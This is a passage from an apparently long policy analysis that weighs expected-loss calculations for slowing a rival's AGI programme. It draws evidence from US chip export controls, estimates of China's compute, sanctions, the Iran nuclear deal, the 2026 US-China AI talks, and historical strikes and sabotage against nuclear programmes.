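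A state can also lower its own *L*. The resilience programme that Frelinger and Mueller propose would do this if it worked, and the benefit would appear in every row of the table. Suppose it cut *L* from 200 to 100. At *p* = 0.60, the best available result would improve from 76, with an attack, to 44, with interdiction. The programme would therefore be worth up to 32 to the state, which would no longer have a reason to attack.

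The same quantities appear in research on preventive war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make such a war over AGI more or less likely. According to Import AI, a newsletter, they include the expected shift in the balance of power (roughly *L*), the effectiveness of the preventive strategies (*e*) and their costs (*C*). Duck of Minerva, an international-relations blog, uses *C* and *L* to explain why the United States attacked Iraq in 2003 but not North Korea. *C* was much higher for North Korea because it could inflict heavy damage on America and its allies with conventional weapons, and *L* was lower because a North Korean bomb would have changed relatively little. Washington also badly misjudged *p*, since Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction.

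### What an attack might cost

The figure of 40 for an attack could stand for a 2 per cent chance of a war that costs 2,000, if the direct cost of the operation is small enough to ignore. If the chance of war is 5 per cent, the figure rises to 100, which rules out attack at both values of *L*. If the chance is 1 per cent, the figure falls to 20, and attack is the best option above about *p* = 0.43, even when *L* is only 100.

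When *L* is 100, no value of *p* justifies an attack if the chance of war is above 1.9 per cent, and the limit rises to 3.4 per cent when *L* is 200. I doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of war after an attack on a nuclear power's data centres to within a couple of percentage points, because no state has tried it.

*The Economic Consequences of a War in Iraq*, written before the invasion, reviewed several earlier wars and found that nations had consistently underestimated what they would cost. Bilmes and Stiglitz (2006) estimated early that year that the Iraq war could cost up to $2 trillion, and within months they thought the figure looked low.

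Estimates of the cost of *not* fighting can be just as doubtful. The economists Davis, Murphy and Topel found that the Iraq war might be worth its cost once they included the dangers of leaving Saddam Hussein in power. Marginal Revolution's *Economic costs and benefits of the Iraq War* (2006) praised their work but strongly doubted its assumption that his rule raised the chance of a major terrorist attack by four percentage points every year.

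The estimated loss from a war also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose 800 of the 2,000 falls on the deciding state and the rest on the rival and other countries. A government that counts only its own losses puts the loss from an attack at 16, and with *L* = 100 it should attack whenever *p* is above one in three. If it counts everyone's losses, it should never attack. Counting everyone's losses also changes *L*. It raises *L* because a system that escapes human control could harm every country, but it also lowers *L* because part of what a state loses when its rival gets ahead is the rival's gain.

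Some people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. The medical formula accounts for this judgement with a factor that weights harm from the treatment against harm from the disease. If a government counted harm from its own attack double, that harm would rise from 40 to 80, which would rule out attack even at *L* = 200.

### Risk aversion and very large losses

A risk-averse state gives large losses extra weight. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of disutility, that badness grows with the square of the loss. With *L* = 200, the chance of war alone gives attack a badness score of 80,000. Interdiction scores at most about 26,000, even if the rival would otherwise be certain to succeed. Attack is therefore never the best option for this state, whereas a risk-neutral state, which looks only at expected loss, would attack when *p* is above 0.53.

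Risk aversion can also make a state more willing to attack. If leaders think the rival's success would be twice as bad as the war, so that *L* is 4,000, squaring the losses lowers the threshold for attack from about 0.027 to 0.017. Risk aversion makes a state try harder to avoid whatever it considers the worst outcome, which for some leaders would be domination by the rival.

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, note that the US Office of Management and Budget and most international regulators recommend risk neutrality, while homeland security decisions are often extremely risk averse. Risk neutrality makes sense for an agency that takes thousands of small gambles, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out. A state that may get only one chance to avoid a nuclear war has a better excuse for being risk averse, but it still has to take the probabilities into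 account. Schneier (2011), in *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis*, reproduces an earlier complaint by Mueller and Stewart that officials fixate on worst cases and neglect how likely they are, which is different from risk aversion.

The results are fragile when the possible losses are very large. Mueller and Stewart ask how many terrorist attacks a year the United States would have to face, without any security measures, to justify $75 billion of annual spending that halved the risk. For attacks the size of the Boston Marathon bombing, which they put at about $500 million each, the answer is 300 a year. The country clearly did not face anywhere near that many. For a nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, costing $5 trillion, the answer is 0.03 a year, or one every 33 years. Nobody can show from experience whether the true rate is one in 33 years or one in 3,000, so a supporter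 and an opponent of the spending can both claim to be right.

The same thing happens with AI if someone sets *L* at 20,000, perhaps because they think a rival's superintelligence would ruin the future. Attack is then the best option whenever *p* is above about 0.005. But an opponent can reply that a nuclear war might ruin the future too, and raise the loss assigned to it from 2,000 to 200,000. At a 2 per cent chance of war, the threshold rises to 0.67. The recommendation changes from attacking on a slight suspicion to attacking only when the rival will probably succeed, although neither side has produced any evidence.

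### Combining measures

The table assumes the state chooses only one response, which is unrealistic and makes the harsher ones look better than they are. Suppose instead that each measure removes its usual share of whatever danger the others leave. Negotiation and export controls together leave 0.75 × 0.70, or 52.5 per cent of the danger, at a cost of 4. They remove more of the danger than interdiction does, at a lower cost, so the state would never choose interdiction by itself. Adding interdiction to the pair leaves 31.5 per cent at a cost of 12, nearly matching what an attack achieves at a cost of 40. Attack alone is then never the best option at *L* = 200. Adding an attack to all three would be worthwhile only above *p* = 0.91, and only if the talks continued despite the bombing, which seems unlikely.

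Measures may overlap, however. Export controls and sabotage could both work by making chips scarce, in which case the second would reduce the risk by less than it would alone. Sabotage could also end the talks. At *p* = 0.40 and *L* = 100, all three measures together give an expected loss of 24.6, slightly better than 25 for negotiation and export controls. But if there is an even chance that the rival discovers the interdiction and ends the talks, so that negotiation achieves nothing, the expected loss rises to 26.7. The state would then do better to leave interdiction out. If it has enough time, it could instead start with talks and hold interdiction in reserve.

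Speeding up one's own programme is harder to fit into the table because it changes the other numbers. In a model from RAND, the choice is a trade-off between the perceived benefits of arriving first and the perceived risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment. Suppose speeding up costs 5 and removes half the danger. At *p* = 0.40 and *L* = 100, the expected loss is 25, which is better than any single response in the table. But suppose the rival speeds up in reply, raising *p* to 0.50, and the haste adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident costing 1,000. The expected loss is then 40, the same as preparing only.

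*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a more destructive war raises the threshold for striking first, as in the example above, but in its model of an AGI race, the damage from a disaster does not affect the threshold for deploying a system. The AGI model assumes that the state in second place ends up dominated in every field, which is far from certain if that state still has nuclear weapons.

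### Delay is not prevention

The example stops after two years. A measure that delays the rival until month 25 therefore counts as removing the danger, even if the rival succeeds in month 30. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would probably slow AI progress and not halt it permanently. The same is probably true of most measures in the table.

The value of a delay depends on what the state does with the time. If half of the danger that each measure removed comes back later, every *e* is halved and every threshold doubles. At *L* = 200 the thresholds are then the same as in the original example at *L* = 100, and attack is again never best. The share that comes back could also differ between measures. An agreement might last and lead to a better one, while a government whose data centres have been bombed might rebuild them underground and want the capability more than before.

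## How much can talks, export controls and sanctions slow a rival?

The worked example used invented values of *e*, 0.30 for export controls and 0.25 for negotiation. Evidence from real controls, sanctions and talks narrows the range somewhat. This evidence is best for American controls on AI chips, because researchers can count chips. Most of the evidence on sanctions and talks comes from nuclear programmes.

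### From a missing chip to a weaker rival

The argument for chip controls is that if China can't buy advanced chips, its developers will have less compute. They will then run fewer experiments and train smaller models, so their best systems will be less capable and the Chinese armed forces will get good military AI later. The controls lose some of their effect at each of these steps.

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just inside the limits. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before the United States banned those too. The H800 did arithmetic about as fast as the H100, then Nvidia's leading chip, and differed mainly in its slower links to other chips. The next design, the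 H20, was far slower at arithmetic but had high memory bandwidth, which matters more for running a finished model than for training one. Chinese customers bought roughly 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025.

China can also get round a ban by smuggling chips, making its own or drawing on stockpiles. A Chinese company can use chips without owning them by renting time in a Malaysian data centre, which American rules generally allowed until November 2026.

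Compute only loosely limits capability, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less of it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Developers who are behind can also train on the outputs of a better model, or download it if its owner has released it.

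The last step in the argument, from capability to military use, may be the weakest. A program that sorts intelligence reports or steers a drone can run on modest hardware. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an open model from the American company Meta into a military tool. Chip controls do little to prevent uses like these. They make more sense against a capability that only the largest systems would have, and most people who worry about AGI imagine it as that kind of capability.

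### What China may buy, and what it has bought

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began judging licence applications to export chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. A maker may ship to China no more than half of what it ships to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the government collects a 25 per cent tariff on chips that pass through the country. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned.

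The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, calculated in March that the rule could let through up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power China could make for itself that year. Far fewer arrived, and for much of 2026 Beijing did more than Washington to keep H200s out of China. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to push its technology firms towards domestic chips. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China, from the H200 and related chips, in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

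The US government had meanwhile moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented computing power. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced American chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit is low, equal to about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, which gives Chinese firms a reason to describe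 their work that way.

### Counting China's compute

Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of an H100. ChinaTalk uses this unit to add up four sources of Chinese compute:

| Source | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
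| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figures for legal purchases and Chinese-made chips come largely from company reports and sales estimates. The figures for smuggled and rented compute come from Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a random value for each uncertain input, many thousands of times, and record the spread of results. A colleague independently estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident in its estimate only to within an order of magnitude. China's total would be about an eighth of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers have sold worldwide.

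Researchers have studied smuggling most closely. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It bases this figure on two estimates. The diversion estimate starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Its median is about 530,000. The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each seems to handle, and its median is about 700,000.

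The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI estimates it at 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25, partly by analogy with tax evasion. A single case can also change the estimates substantially. When American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. Customs records give some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

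Epoch AI says its median estimate would be about a third of China's compute, but that total excludes what Chinese companies rent abroad. Including ChinaTalk's figure for rented compute lowers the share to about 22 per cent. By ChinaTalk's figures, rented compute already makes up 36 per cent of China's total. But the Institute for Progress expects it to reach a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

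The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. If that is right, the ban didn't keep those developers from the hardware. The patterns can't show whether the developers broke the law, because the chips could have been in China or in Malaysia, where using them was legal at the time.

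### Turning lost compute into lost time

A deciding state cares about delay, and a count of chips doesn't give one directly. A rough conversion is possible if the rival needs a certain amount of compute for a decisive capability and its supply grows steadily:

delay = *g* × log₂(compute without the measure / compute with it)

Here *g* is the number of months the rival takes to double its compute, so a measure that halves the rival's compute delays it by *g* months. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide doubles about every nine months. If China's supply grows at that pace, *g* is 9. But if the compute needed for a given result also halves every eight months, the rival makes up for the lost compute in 4.2 months.

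| Measure | Delay if only chips improve | Delay if training also gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all smuggling | 2.3 months | 1.1 months |
| Stop all renting abroad | 5.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Stop both | 9.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Withhold a million H200s | 3.9 months | 1.8 months |
| All controls since 2022, if China would otherwise have a third of the world's compute | 11 months | 5.2 months |

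The first four rows use ChinaTalk's medians and count an H200 as one H100. The "third" in the last row is a guess, since nobody knows what China would have bought in an open market. The estimates also assume that a shortage of compute is what holds China back and that the country's total compute is what matters, although a government could concentrate its chips on one project. If China's supply grows more slowly than the world's, the delays are longer.

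To use these delays in the worked example, suppose the rival would be equally likely to succeed in any month of the two-year window. A measure that delays it by *d* months then moves *d*/24 of the danger past the end of the window, so *e* = *d*/24. For all the controls since 2022, *e* would be between 0.22 and 0.46, a range that includes the example's invented 0.30. But forecasts of China's progress already include those controls, and Washington must now decide on the next measure. Even a complete end to renting abroad would give an *e* of only 0.11 to 0.24.

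Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, says that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones. China might have trailed without any controls, so the controls may account for only part of that gap, and Chinese performance alone can't show how large a part. Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States safely slow its own work. Nobody had a clear answer, so the value of any extra months is also undecided.

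The cost of controls, *C*, is also hard to estimate. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that it has enough unfilled orders to sell the chips elsewhere. If so, most of the computing power goes to other customers and the loss to the American economy is small.

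Chinese retaliation could cost the United States much more. In October 2025, shortly after Washington extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed firms, Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and many weapons. Both governments suspended their measures within weeks. China's commerce ministry has also threatened unspecified countermeasures against the November rule.

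### Did the controls build a competitor?

President Trump stated the main objection to the controls in November 2026, when he said of chips for China that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports the remark and notes that he also said he wanted to sell China only older chips. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese-made chips already supply twice as much compute as legal imports, though the newsletter says they may not perform as well as their makers promise. Every Chinese firm that loses access to Nvidia also becomes a customer for Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, and the firm's orders pay for Huawei to develop better chips.

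Supporters of the controls answer that China is still a long way behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is limited most by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. Even the 4 per cent depends on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million Nvidia H200 chips would have given China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. The Hudson Institute points out that executives at Chinese companies also complain about shortages. Martin Lau, president of the internet company Tencent, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China".

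Beijing had its own reasons to build a chip industry. It set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal the following year, long before the AI controls. Its behaviour in 2026 also suggests that selling chips to China wouldn't end the effort. Offered H200s, the government kept most of them out. Had it let in the 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong, the formula above implies that Chinese developers would have gained one to two and a half months. Beijing apparently thought that protecting its own chipmakers was worth more. (It might have chosen differently if earlier controls hadn't taught it that Washington could cut off supplies.)

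Both sides can be right, because the benefit and the harm arrive at different times. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese production grows towards 2030. If a decisive capability is possible in 2028, controls that hold China back until then are valuable, even if they leave it with a stronger chip industry in 2035. If the capability is fifteen years away, the controls may slow China in the early years, when a delay doesn't matter, and speed it up later, when the capability is within reach. Officials who agree about the chip industry could therefore disagree about the controls because they expect AGI at different dates.

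### Sanctions and the programmes that never start

Besides restricting technology, sanctions can freeze a rival's assets, block loans, cut off aid or ban purchases of its oil. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, judged that roughly a third of the sanctions they studied had at least partly succeeded. When Pape re-examined 40 of those successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he accepted only five. Estimates depend heavily on what counts as success. Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho (2016) found that targeted United Nations sanctions forced a change of behaviour about a tenth of the time, but limited what the target could do a little over a quarter of the time. Chip controls are meant to limit what China can do, since nobody expects them to make it abandon AI.

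Counts like these can badly mislead when the sanctions are meant to stop nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), found that American sanctions were ineffective at halting programmes already under way, but argued that the threat of sanctions had kept other states from starting one. From the late 1970s, American law made sanctions against would-be nuclear states much more likely, so a government that depended on American trade or protection knew in advance that seeking a bomb would put that trade or protection at risk.

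Counting only the sanctions that were imposed can understate how well a sanctions policy works, because the threat of sanctions has already deterred some states. Researchers call this a selection problem. Suppose 20 governments would build a bomb if nobody threatened them with sanctions. The threat dissuades 12, mostly those with the most to lose. The other eight go ahead, the United States sanctions them, and one gives up. Anyone counting imposed sanctions would find one success in eight, although the policy stopped 13 of the 20 programmes. The eight were also the hardest to stop, since they went ahead despite the threat.

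Governments that never start a nuclear weapons programme leave little trace, so Miller looked for them indirectly. He used country data from 1950 to 2000 to test whether dependence on the United States made a state less likely to pursue a bomb once the threat of American sanctions was credible. He also studied South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on American protection and gave up weapons work under American pressure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and tighter rules on nuclear exports spread in the same period, so timing alone would be weak evidence that the threat worked. Comparing more and less dependent states gives better evidence, although those states differ in other ways too.

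Miller's result suggests that threatening sanctions over AI is less likely to work on China than on other countries. China has a large AI programme and doesn't rely on Washington for its security, which makes it much more like the eight governments than the 12. The United States has also imposed most of its chip controls already, and a penalty that is in place whatever a state does gives it no reason to hold back. To deter China, the United States would have to threaten a new penalty for something China hasn't yet done, such as starting a state project to build superintelligence. Smaller countries that need American chips for their data centres are easier to deter, but few people worry that one of them will reach AGI first.

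### What the Iran deal achieved

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers is the best-measured case of slowing a programme by agreement. The negotiators concentrated on breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated this at two to three months before the deal and at least twelve months under it.

They moved from the first figure to the second by limiting physical quantities. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and agreed to use only 5,060 of them for enrichment for ten years. It cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300 and promised not to enrich above 3.67 per cent for fifteen years. International inspectors could monitor centrifuge production for twenty years and uranium mines and mills for twenty-five. If Iran objected to a visit to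 a suspicious site, the agreed procedure required a decision and access within 24 days.

The deal lengthened Iran's breakout time, giving other governments about nine months more to respond if Iran tried to build a bomb. This is easily confused with delaying a bomb by nine months, but while Iran kept to the limits the programme hardly moved towards a weapon at all. The extra warning mattered a lot to a state that needed six months to organise a response, because two or three months' notice would have been too little. Breakout time includes only the time needed to produce the uranium. Building a working weapon would have taken longer, by an amount that intelligence agencies disputed.

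The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran stayed within the main limits until mid-2019. By April 2021 it had restricted the inspectors and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, put the breakout time at about twelve days. Iran was by then much closer to a bomb than before the agreement, partly because it had learned to run better centrifuges.

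The limits on Iran's nuclear programme held for about three and a half years from January 2016, though they were meant to last ten to twenty-five. In return, Iran received sanctions relief. The US Treasury estimated that Iran could freely use a little over $50 billion of the assets it regained, and critics feared that some of this would fund armed groups abroad. They also objected that the main limits would expire. Supporters can reply that Washington withdrew from the deal long before that could happen, so the record doesn't show how it would have finished. It does show that how long an agreement lasts depends on the deciding state as well as on the rival. An analyst in Washington who estimates *e* for a deal with China should include the chance that a later American president withdraws from it.

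### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China have agreed on much less. Their officials met once in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi revived the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think talks on AI safety would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That could benefit the United States even if the talks did not slow China's programme, though China could learn about the American programme in the same way.

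The US and Chinese governments had held their first session of AI talks by 24 September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The next day, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Neither statement limits what a developer may train, how many chips it may use or when it may release a model.

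Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a slightly larger agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Back in Washington, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent then said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, which is much harder for software than for centrifuges.

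On the record of the talks held so far, the *e* for negotiation should be close to zero, far below the 0.25 used in the worked example. With *e* at zero and *C* at 1, negotiation comes out one point worse than preparing only, so the talks need some other benefit to be worth holding, which the incident channel might provide. If an American agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, a quick and credible explanation could keep Beijing from treating it as an attack. A lower risk of accidental war would help the deciding state whichever other measures it chose. The talks could also lead to real limits later, as an interim agreement in 2013 led to the Iran deal.

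### When pressure helps talks and when it ends them

Sanctions can push a rival to accept a deal by making it less attractive to carry on without one, but only if the rival believes that accepting will end them. Both conditions seem to have held for Iran by 2013. Sanctions had cut its oil exports by roughly half, and Washington had signalled that it could accept a small enrichment programme, so Iran had something to gain by agreeing. After 2018 the economic pressure was again severe, but the United States had reimposed sanctions while Iran was complying with the deal. Iran then had less reason to trust promises of relief, and it expanded its nuclear programme.

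Pressure also gives the rival time to build something to bargain with. Iran had fewer than 200 centrifuges when serious talks began in 2003 and about 19,000 when it accepted limits ten years later. It probably valued some of those machines more as concessions than as a route to a bomb.

In 2026 Washington held back some of its pressure for the sake of the talks. Trump reportedly put off tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen meeting, and Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* quotes him saying that nobody would want "to insult China just before you get there". But the remote-access rule came out three days before he met Xi. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Beijing opposed the rule, but the meeting went ahead and Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks. Moderate pressure evidently didn't end the talks,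 but neither side had yet been asked to give anything up in them, so China had little reason to walk out.

If the talks turn to real limits, access to chips is the most obvious thing Washington could offer in return, but its value is already falling. Beijing refused most of the H200s it could have had, so promising more would gain Washington very little. Blackwell chips and rented compute are worth more, judging by the Chinese models apparently trained on Blackwells and Beijing's complaints about the November rule. Trump has suggested he might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once the chips are no longer the most advanced. By then China may be making enough memory to need them less, and Washington would get less for them than it could today.

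## How much time do sabotage and attack buy?

A state can carry out sabotage or an attack by itself, which is much of their appeal. Talks need the rival's consent, and export controls need help from other governments and companies. In the worked example, interdiction was assumed to remove 40 per cent of the danger over two years, and an attack 70 per cent. No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI programme, so most of the evidence comes from nuclear sites. In each case, the damage, the delay and the rival's later choices need to be assessed separately, because an attack can destroy its target and still leave the attacker worse off.

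### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had placed it under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. It is hard to establish how long the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb, because the reactor may have mattered less to the weapons effort than Israel feared. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, concludes that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how. Iraq would have needed another reactor, free of inspectors, to make plutonium in quantity.

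Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, and also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

Amos Yadlin, whose scheme for Iran appeared earlier, flew in the raid and defends it. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* quotes his claim that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes never fully resumed, and counters that UN inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War were surprised by how extensive its programme was. Who is right depends on what Saddam Hussein would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. If he would have sought a bomb in the 1980s anyway, the raid took away his easier route and probably gained Israel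 some years. If he would have settled for know-how, the raid led him to seek the bomb it was meant to prevent. In either case, the Gulf War and the inspections that followed finally stopped Iraq, and Israeli planners could not have counted on them in 1981.

The Syrian case looks better for the attacker. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar that North Korea had helped to build and that had not started operating. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and that few leaders condemned the raid. Syria is not known to have tried again. It had a single crucial site and relied on a foreign supplier, so it could not easily replace what it had lost. Civil war broke out four years later, so it is impossible to tell how long the delay would have lasted in a stable country.

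Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center brief suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding costs too much. A state that can already make its own nuclear fuel can rebuild faster and has influential people with a stake in doing so, and the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. Braut-Hegghammer offers this only as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly. If it holds for AI, an attack would do least good against states as advanced as the United States and China.

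### Stuxnet and the sabotage of Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, in 2009 and 2010. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally acknowledged it. In late 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies nuclear programmes, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration had internally estimated the delay at 18 months to two years, and that some experts inside and outside the government doubted those estimates.

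Ivanka Barzashka questioned Stuxnet's effectiveness in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), using IAEA records that show Iran's production of enriched uranium kept growing. She judged the evidence of any effect to be circumstantial, and thought that Stuxnet might even have helped Tehran in the end by exposing weaknesses that Iran could then fix.

Iran's spare capacity explains part of the disagreement. In November 2009 fewer than half of the centrifuges installed at Natanz were enriching uranium, so Iran could lose 1,000 machines without producing any less. Defenders of the operation can answer that Iran would have expanded faster without it. The production figures aren't enough to test this claim, because they cover only what Iran did, and the length of the delay depends on what Iran would have done without the operation.

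Iran's responses to later sabotage are easier to see. After an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in July 2020, Iran announced plans to build a replacement inside the nearby mountains. In April 2021, two days after sabotage cut the plant's power, it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, far above its previous level. Iran may have wanted to take both steps anyway, but the sabotage gave it an opportunity. An analyst who counted only the broken machines would have missed the deeper site and the more dangerous uranium.

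### Iran since June 2025

Israel bombed Iran for twelve days in June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme ranged from months to many years.

President Trump said at once that the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. A leaked first assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at a few months. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, countered that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in early July a Pentagon spokesman estimated the setback at one to two years, probably closer to two. Israel's atomic energy commission claimed it was many years. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. Among independent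 analysts, the Institute for Science and International Security judged that the attacks had effectively destroyed the enrichment programme, but warned about uranium and spare centrifuges that might have survived. Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* argued that the first Israeli strikes had pulled Iran back from the threshold only slightly, and probably only for a while.

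These estimates conflict less than they seem to because they measure the time needed for different things. A country might restart a few centrifuges in months but take years to rebuild an industrial plant. It might also make one bomb quickly, without the plant, from uranium it had already enriched. A state that fears a first bomb should care most about how long that one bomb would take.

American intelligence later made an estimate of that kind for Iran. According to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, analysts thought before June 2025 that Iran could make the uranium and build a weapon in about three to six months, and afterwards that it would take nine months to a year. A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026, and after two months the estimate had not changed. The United States had aimed mostly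 at conventional forces, and some analysts think that few nuclear targets remained that were easy and safe to destroy.

The strikes therefore added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to. According to Just Security, American agencies had consistently assessed before the attack that Iran was not working on a weapon. The 2015 deal had added about nine months to Iran's breakout time. That is not quite the same measure, but the comparison is awkward for supporters of the strikes, which also drove out the inspectors the deal had brought in.

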